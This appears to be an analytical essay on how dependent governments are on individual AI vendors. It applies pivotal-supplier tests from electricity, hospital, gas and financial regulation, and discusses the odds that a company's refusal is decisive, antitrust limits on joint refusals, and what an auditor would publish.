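A company deciding whether to refuse a task doesn't know what the others will do. Suppose any one of *n* vendors could do all the work, there is no fallback, and each of the others refuses independently with probability *p*. The company's refusal stops the work only if all the others refuse as well:

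chance that one refusal is decisive = *p*^(*n* − 1)

| Number of vendors | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 48% |

The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely any developer is to refuse. If there are four vendors and each has a 50% chance of refusing, a company that refuses gives up the contract and has a 12.5% chance of stopping the work, because the other three must also refuse. A 12.5% chance of preventing something terrible may still be worth losing a contract, and some people would refuse to take part even if it made no difference.

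The formula covers the case where every vendor has ample capacity. When capacity is tight, one refusal is more likely to matter. If *k* of the *n* vendors have to withdraw to cause a shortage, a company is decisive when exactly *k* − 1 of the others refuse. For equal vendors, the chance of that is:

(number of ways to choose *k* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 vendors) × *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

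In the market with four suppliers of 50 units each and demand of 100, *k* is 3. At *p* = 0.5, the chance is 3 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 37.5%, three times as high as when all four have to refuse.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because the same events affect every developer. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a scandal that would make each of the other developers 90% likely to refuse, and that without it each is only 10% likely to refuse. Each one's overall chance of refusing is still 50%. But with four developers, the chance that one refusal is decisive rises from 12.5% under independence to 36.5%, and with eight it rises from 0.8% to 24%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case where the scandal happens and the others are likely to refuse together.

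Shared pressure can just as easily make developers less likely to refuse. Every developer saw the government ban Anthropic and label it a supply-chain risk, and all of them face the Pentagon's demand for an "any lawful use" clause. If these pressures lowered *p* from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of being decisive among four vendors would fall to 0.8%.

Rivalry makes a joint refusal less likely than the formula implies. When one vendor leaves, the others can take over its work, so its refusal may make them keener to supply. In the extreme case, one company always supplies when the rest refuse, so no single refusal is ever decisive, even if each company refuses half the time. An early refusal may instead encourage the others to refuse. If it raised *p*, each vendor's probability of refusing, from 0.5 to 0.7 for the other three, the chance that all three refused would rise from 12.5% to 34%.

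### Would they refuse together?

Companies can be jointly pivotal without intending to act together. Electricity generators may not need to coordinate, because each can gain from high prices without an agreement, as Perekhodtsev and colleagues showed. But an AI developer that refuses a use on principle loses revenue, and the rival that accepts it gains. So the incentives that help generators raise prices in parallel tend to break up a joint refusal by AI developers.

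In February, Google and OpenAI employees tried to hold a joint refusal together with a letter urging their companies to adopt Anthropic's two limits. The employees could press their companies but could not withhold the models. By 1 May, both companies had agreed to put their technology on classified networks.

Those agreements do not prove that the letter failed. Google and OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks, which Anthropic had also been willing to do. Whether the letter failed depends on whether they also agreed to the two uses that Anthropic refused. OpenAI says its contract restricts both, but in July Senator Warren's office complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the coalition refusing mass surveillance is complete,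 partial, or nonexistent.

Antitrust law limits how far AI developers could go in agreeing to refuse together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and it can apply even when the customer is a government. In 1983 about a hundred private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington's courts stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were pivotal only as a group, and the city gave in within weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal, however worthy the cause.

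AI developers could argue that their case is different. The court said the lawyers wanted more money for themselves, unlike the civil rights campaigners whose boycott of white merchants it had protected in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Companies that refused to help with mass surveillance would not be asking for a higher price either. But they would still be competitors agreeing not to sell to a customer, and no court seems to have decided whether such a motive would excuse that. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against the agreement.

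The law lets each company decide separately what to refuse. A developer can publish the uses it will refuse, and its rivals can read the list and adopt the same limits for their own reasons. But what each company most needs is a promise that the others will also refuse when the Pentagon offers them the contract, and separate decisions don't provide one. Congress could provide that assurance by banning the use or by exempting joint refusals from antitrust law. The executive branch is unlikely to ask for either, since it is the customer the companies would be refusing.

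## Where does the comparison with electricity fail, and what other tests help?

AI models differ in quality, whereas a megawatt-hour is the same whoever generates it. Much of the work AI does can also wait, while a grid needs power the moment customers switch something on. A government has far more control over who can supply it with AI than an electricity buyer has over power plants, and it keeps most of the relevant figures secret. Any of these differences can make a residual supply index (RSI) misleading. Regulators and economists have faced similar problems with hospitals, gas pipelines and banks' computer systems, and their methods can fill some of the gaps.

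### When the replacement is worse

The RSI treats all models above the pass mark as equally good. An agency that loses its best vendor and falls back on one that barely passes can therefore have an RSI well above 1 while its work gets noticeably worse. A shortage of electricity can cause a blackout, but an agency with a weaker model still produces reports, with more mistakes in them.

Hospitals pose the same problem. An insurer that drops one hospital from its plan can usually send patients to another with free beds, so a pivotal test would seldom find a hospital indispensable, yet patients care a great deal about which hospitals they can use. Capps, Dranove and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Competition and market power in option demand markets*, measured a hospital's market power by what the plan's members would lose without it:

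hospital's contribution = value of the full network − value of the network without that hospital

People choose a health plan before they know what treatment they will need, so the calculation weights each possible illness by its probability. In the paper's example, access to a distant transplant hospital would be worth $60,000 to a healthy young adult if their heart failed, but only $10 if they tore a knee ligament, because closer hospitals treat knees well. Heart failure is so unlikely at that age that a year's access might be worth $5. The hospital cannot charge an insurer much extra for such members, but it can if many members have heart trouble or live nearby.

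For a government, tasks take the place of illnesses. Suppose an agency can use Vendor E, Vendor F or its own staff for each of three tasks. The table shows what each option is worth to the agency, using invented values in millions of dollars a year.

| Task | Vendor E | Vendor F | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Finding software flaws | 20 | 14 | 5 |
| Translating a rare language | 6 | 1 | 3 |

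With every vendor available, the agency picks the best option for each task and gets 10 + 20 + 6 = $36 million. Without E it gets 10 + 14 + 3 = $27 million, so E contributes $9 million. Without F it gets $35 million, so F contributes only $1 million.

The pivotal test can flag a smaller loss and miss a larger one. If F's model reaches the pass mark for finding flaws and F has enough chips, E is not pivotal for that task, even though losing E would cost the agency $6 million a year there. For translation, F's model is useless, so E is the only qualified vendor and its RSI is 0 unless the analyst deducts the work staff could do. Yet losing E for translation would cost only $3 million, because staff can provide half the value.

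The same subtraction works for a coalition of vendors. If both refuse, the agency has only its staff and gets $12 million, a loss of $24 million. That is more than twice the sum of the two separate losses, because each vendor substitutes for the other when only one leaves.

Nobody has a table of values like this for real tasks, so Capps and colleagues inferred the values from patients' choices. In their model, if a patient would pick a hospital with probability *s* when the whole network is available, losing it costs that patient:

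loss = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))

The loss is in abstract units of satisfaction, which an analyst still has to convert to money. It rises steeply with the chance that a patient would choose the hospital, from 0.11 at 10% to 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 90%. Two AI vendors that each do half of an agency's jobs can therefore differ greatly in how much they matter to it. If users pick the first vendor half the time for every kind of job, it contributes 0.69 per job. If they pick the second 90% of the time for half the jobs and 10% of the time for the rest, it contributes an average of 1.20 per job, or 74% more.

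In 1991 data from San Diego, the measure strongly predicted hospitals' profits from managed-care patients. Capps and colleagues also estimated that a merger of three hospitals in the city's southern suburbs would raise prices by more than 10% if costs stayed the same. The courts' usual method, based on how far patients travel, would not have treated those suburbs as a separate market. This evidence comes from only one city, but the RSI has no comparable test outside electricity.

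The Pentagon may already have the data to try it. The logs of its GenAI.mil portal could show whether users pick Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok for each kind of job. Capps and colleagues deliberately studied patients whose insurance removed any price difference between hospitals. Pentagon staff presumably don't pay per query, so price should not distort their choices either. Habit might distort them, though, because Gemini was on the portal first. Users also can't take into account mistakes they don't notice, so an analyst would want test scores as well.

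*The price effects of cross‐market mergers* criticizes models like the one behind the hospital measure for treating an insurer's demand in one market as separate from its demand in others. An agency's tasks may also depend on each other. If intelligence reports are of little use until someone translates the sources, losing the translation model costs more than the $3 million in the table.

A powerful buyer may also keep most of the value. Barrette, Gowrisankaran and Town (2020), in *Countervailing Market Power and Hospital Competition*, found that insurers' bargaining power is an important limit on hospitals' market power. The US government is a larger buyer than any insurer, and it writes the law, so E's $9 million is better treated as an upper limit on what E could extract than as a forecast.

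### Work that can wait

An agency that loses access to a model can leave documents in a queue or hand them to staff, so the harm when the RSI is below 1 may range from minor to disastrous.

The European Union's gas rules deal with this by putting reduced demand into the formula. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* (2017), most member countries must be able to lose their largest piece of gas infrastructure and still meet demand on a day so demanding that it comes once in 20 years. The "N-1" formula compares daily capacities:

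N-1 = (import pipelines + production + storage + liquefied gas terminals − largest piece of infrastructure) ÷ peak demand

The result has to be at least 100%. This is the RSI in all but name, except that it removes a pipeline or a terminal instead of a company. A country that falls short can still comply by showing that customers would cut their use quickly enough through market-based measures, such as contracts that let a supplier interrupt a factory's gas:

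adjusted N-1 = remaining capacity ÷ (peak demand − demand that customers can cut in time)

Suppose a country has 90 units of supply left against peak demand of 100. It fails the test at 90%. If factories have agreed to cut their use by 10 units when asked, it passes at 100%.

The illustrative agency could do the same. When it needed 35 batches of documents a day and Vendor A left, Vendor B could process only 30, for an RSI of 0.86. If staff could take over five batches, the adjusted figure would be 1.0. An auditor should publish both numbers, because the difference shows how much the result depends on the agency's claim that its staff can take over the work. That claim becomes less reliable over time, because analysts who have relied on a model for three years may have moved to other jobs, and the agency can't count them as a reserve unless it keeps them in practice.

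Postponed work needs a different adjustment. Gas that a factory doesn't burn on a cold day is not owed to it later, but unread documents pile up. In the agency's original case, it had ten batches a day to analyse and B needed six months to get its authorisation. By then 1,800 batches would be waiting. B can process 30 a day, of which ten are new, so it would need 90 more days to catch up:

days to catch up = (daily demand × days without a vendor) ÷ (new vendor's daily capacity − daily demand)

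If B could process only ten batches a day, its arrival would raise A's RSI to 1.0, but the backlog would stay at 1,800 indefinitely. An agency that has fallen behind therefore needs a replacement with spare capacity. How much the delay matters depends on the documents. Delaying a review of old archives by nine months harms almost nobody, but a warning of an attack is useless by the next day.

The gas regulation protects the most urgent demand separately. Suppliers must be able to serve households and other protected customers for 30 days if the largest piece of infrastructure fails in an average winter. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission proposed a similar category of protected electricity customers, including hospitals and schools, as part of a plan to merge the gas and electricity rules (NewsIreland.EU's *EU energy security overhaul amid ‘dangerous times’* (2026)). The plan still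 needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

Governments could list their protected AI tasks in the same way and test those first. If only five of the agency's 35 daily batches were urgent, B would have six times the capacity needed for them, so A's departure would be much less serious than an RSI of 0.86 implies.

Another rule in the regulation would be useful for classified networks. A country must count several facilities as one if they depend on the same upstream or downstream pipeline and cannot operate separately. Under that rule, all the models that military users can reach only through Palantir's software would count as a single supply, however many developers made them.

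The N-1 formula measures only capacity, and the regulation calls for a separate analysis of how gas would flow. A pipeline doesn't help if the country at the other end stops sending gas, so governments also have to assess the loss of their largest supplier. An agency likewise needs to calculate what it would lose if a data centre burned down and, separately, if an AI company refused to supply it.

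A test with a pass mark of 100% also doesn't show how large a failure is. In its *Single Largest Infrastructure Disruption (SLID)* study, ENTSOG, the association of European gas network operators, measured how much demand such a disruption would leave unmet. For the agency, knowing that five batches a day would go undone is more informative than knowing that A is pivotal, and it takes no more data to work out.

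### The buyer makes the rules

In the illustrative case, A's RSI today is 0 because B has no authorisation for the secure network, and the agency's own government decides when B gets it. If an official could sign an emergency waiver and have B working within three days, A would be indispensable only while the official had not signed it. Governments can also fund a new developer, buy chips for an open-weight model, or ban a vendor whose presence limited the others' leverage. Electricity regulators can influence supply too, but they can't create a power plant by issuing a waiver.

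This is a serious objection to treating the RSI as a fact about the vendor. The best answer is to calculate it twice, once under current rules and once assuming the government uses its existing powers within the time allowed. In the waiver example, with three days allowed, A's RSI is 0 under current rules and 3.0 with the waiver. The difference measures dependence that the government has chosen, perhaps for good reasons, since the vetting that excludes B may also exclude spies.

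The second calculation should include the cost of switching. An RSI of 3.0 is the same whether the move to B costs $20,000 or $20 million. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law meant to keep technology failures from disrupting finance, takes this into account. It lets regulators designate a technology company as critical to banks and other financial firms, which puts the company under direct supervision. One of the four criteria is how hard the company would be to replace, and it has two parts:

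- whether there are real alternatives, even partial ones, given the number of competitors, the company's market share and how complex or proprietary its technology is
- how difficult it would be to move data and work to another provider, given the cost, the time and the risk of something going wrong on the way

The second part covers the difficulty of switching providers, which the RSI reduces to replacement time. A bank might find an equally good provider and still be stuck with its current one because the move would take two years or could corrupt its records.

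Under the rules reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 1*, regulators normally examine a company further only if it meets all the initial conditions, including one on how hard it is to replace. So a provider that nearly every bank uses, but that each could replace over a weekend, should not qualify. On 18 November 2025 the regulators published their first list of critical providers, which named 19 companies, including large cloud companies, data centres and network operators (Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025)). The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps because banks' reliance on AI developers was too recent or too easy to reverse, but it did include the cloud companies on which those developers run.

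Applying DORA's criteria takes more judgement than calculating a ratio, and two regulators could reasonably disagree about a given company. The criteria suit a periodic review of which vendors deserve attention, but a commander in February could not have used them to determine whether the military could get through the next day without Claude.

A government can also design its systems to depend less on any one vendor. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a response to the Anthropic dispute, proposes military software with replaceable models. Data would first enter a layer that records its origin. One or more commercial models would then analyse it and return their results in a common format. State-controlled software would choose which model to use, apply the government's own restrictions and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. No output could trigger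 an important action without an authorised person's approval, and the system would log which version of which model had contributed.

The common format should shorten replacement time, because the rest of the system would not depend on one vendor's quirks. Wei and Shu also want each system to have a degraded mode, so that it can still work in a reduced way when a model is unavailable. Before buying, the military would check whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or lost its certification. This check is a qualitative pivotal-supplier test, and it covers the loss of only one supplier.

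The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu keep the details of their own framework, the Energetic Paradigm, as a trade secret, so readers can't tell from the paper how well it would work. A common format may also waste the abilities that made one model worth buying. Somebody also has to build the layer that switches between models. If Palantir builds it, the Pentagon would still depend on an integrator, as it does with Maven.

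Whether replaceability is desirable is as much a political question as a technical one. Emil Michael would presumably welcome Wei and Shu's design. The Google and OpenAI employees who wanted vendors' refusals to restrain the Pentagon would have reason to dislike it, because it moves control of the restrictions from the vendor to the government they were meant to bind.

Replacement plans are easy to write and leave untested. Under the EU gas regulation, countries are expected to simulate a supply crisis and respond in real time at least once between updates of their emergency plans. An agency could do the same by switching off its main model for a day and giving the work to the backup. If staff and the backup finished eight of ten batches to the required standard, the agency would have a measured RSI of 0.8 and a list of what went wrong. A one-day test is too short to show how the backup would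 perform over a month, but it is far better evidence than assurances from a vendor or an official.

### Secret figures and convenient claims

An electricity monitor can look up the capacity of every plant, but most of the figures for a classified AI task are secret, and the people who know them have reasons to distort them. A vendor wants investors to think it is indispensable but antitrust lawyers to think it is replaceable. Officials also have mixed motives, as the Pentagon's conflicting accounts of its dependence on Claude showed.

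US contracting law creates a public record of agencies' claims that a supplier is indispensable. Federal agencies normally have to open contracts to competition, but an agency can deal with a single company if no other responsible source can meet its needs. It must then write a justification that describes its market research, lists any other companies that wrote to express interest, and explains what it might do to remove the barriers to competition next time. In most cases, it must publish the justification within two weeks of the award, with confidential material removed.

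In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published a justification for paying Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a data system for selecting people to deport and tracking their departures. ICE argued that no other company could provide the system without unacceptable delay. The agency wanted a prototype by 25 September, and Palantir had worked with its data for more than a decade.

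This is about as close as a public document comes to a pivotal test, because it names a task, a supplier and a deadline. But ICE chose the deadline. Although Palantir may well have been the only company that could deliver in five months, a rival might have managed in two years. The document also doesn't report testing a rival's product against a pass mark, so readers can't tell how much of Palantir's advantage comes from quality and how much from its head start.

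The law makes that ambiguity hard to avoid. For some follow-on contracts, an agency may treat the original supplier as the only source if switching would cause unacceptable delays or duplicate costs that competition would not recover. "Only source" can therefore mean the only supplier that could deliver soon enough, or the only one that could do so at a sensible price.

The officials who write these documents also have an incentive to overclaim. A competition takes months and may end in a protest from the loser, while a sole-source award lets staff keep a system they know. The chosen vendor has no reason to object, and it often understands the technical requirements better than anyone in the agency. Rivals can challenge the award, but a small developer may not want to antagonize an agency it hopes to sell to.

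A single justification is therefore weak evidence that a vendor is indispensable. But if an agency makes the same claim at every renewal and never removes the barriers it identified, the dependence is real, even if the agency is partly to blame for it.

The absence of a justification means very little, because the Pentagon often buys new technology through prototype agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from the usual competition rules. Secret contracts may also leave no public trace.

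An outsider who can't get capacity figures can look at behaviour instead. Bushnell and colleagues describe a "conduct and impact" test, which some US grid operators use instead of a pivotal test. The operator checks whether a generator has bid unusually high and whether the bid affected the price. For AI, an auditor would record each refusal, slowdown or price rise, then look for work that went undone or became more expensive.

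Anthropic clearly refused two uses, but the impact of its refusal is unknown because outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon tried either use with another model. The test also misses the most successful threats, where an agency gives in before the vendor has to refuse anything.

The registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep under DORA are a better long-term source of data. The European supervisors used them to choose the critical providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Firms report on the register's standard form how hard each provider would be to replace, whether they have an exit plan, and whether they have identified an alternative. They may still fill it in carelessly, but they answer to a supervisor and are not in the middle of a negotiation at the time.

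An equivalent for US agencies would list every task that depends on a model, along with the vendor, host, integrator and planned replacement. The Department of Health and Human Services seems to have had no such list, since it did not tell employees to look for their dependencies on Claude until after the ban.

### What would an auditor have to publish?

The gas regulation gives a good idea of the detail needed. Its template for regional risk assessments requires countries that calculate N-1 together to identify the infrastructure they removed, give the value of every term in the formula, including intermediate figures, and explain their methods and assumptions. An equivalent record for the illustrative agency might look like this, with invented test scores:

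| What to publish | Illustrative entry for Vendor A |
|---|---|
| Task, network and date | Analysing documents on the secure network, 1 December |
| Pass mark and scores | 90% of key facts correct; A 96%, B 94%, C 81%, open-weight model 78% |
| Time allowed and replacement time | 30 days allowed; B needs six months |
| Rivals' capacity after A leaves | B, 30 batches a day once authorised, on chips it shares with nobody |
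| Committed and fallback supply | None at this standard |
| Demand | 10 batches on a normal day, 60 in a crisis; staff could do 3 |
| Government rules assumed | Current authorisations, no emergency waiver |
| RSI before counting staff | 0 after 30 days; after six months, 3.0 on a normal day and 0.5 in a crisis |

With these entries, a reader can redo the arithmetic and see which assumption to dispute. A reader who thinks 90% is too strict, for example, can check that C would qualify only at a pass mark of 81% or lower. The auditor should also say who ran the tests and whether a drill confirmed the replacement time, because an estimate from B's sales staff deserves less trust.

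The capacity and demand figures for a classified task would probably have to stay secret, but the auditor could publish the RSI as a range, such as 0.8 to 1.0, because a ratio alone reveals neither figure. An inspector general, or another official who has the right clearance and no part in the purchase, could repeat the calculation from the full record.

An auditor would have to publish at least the task, the pass mark, the time allowed, the names of the qualifying vendors and any committed or fallback supply for outsiders to check anything. Outsiders could then confirm an RSI of 0, but for any higher figure they would have to trust whoever had seen the quantities.
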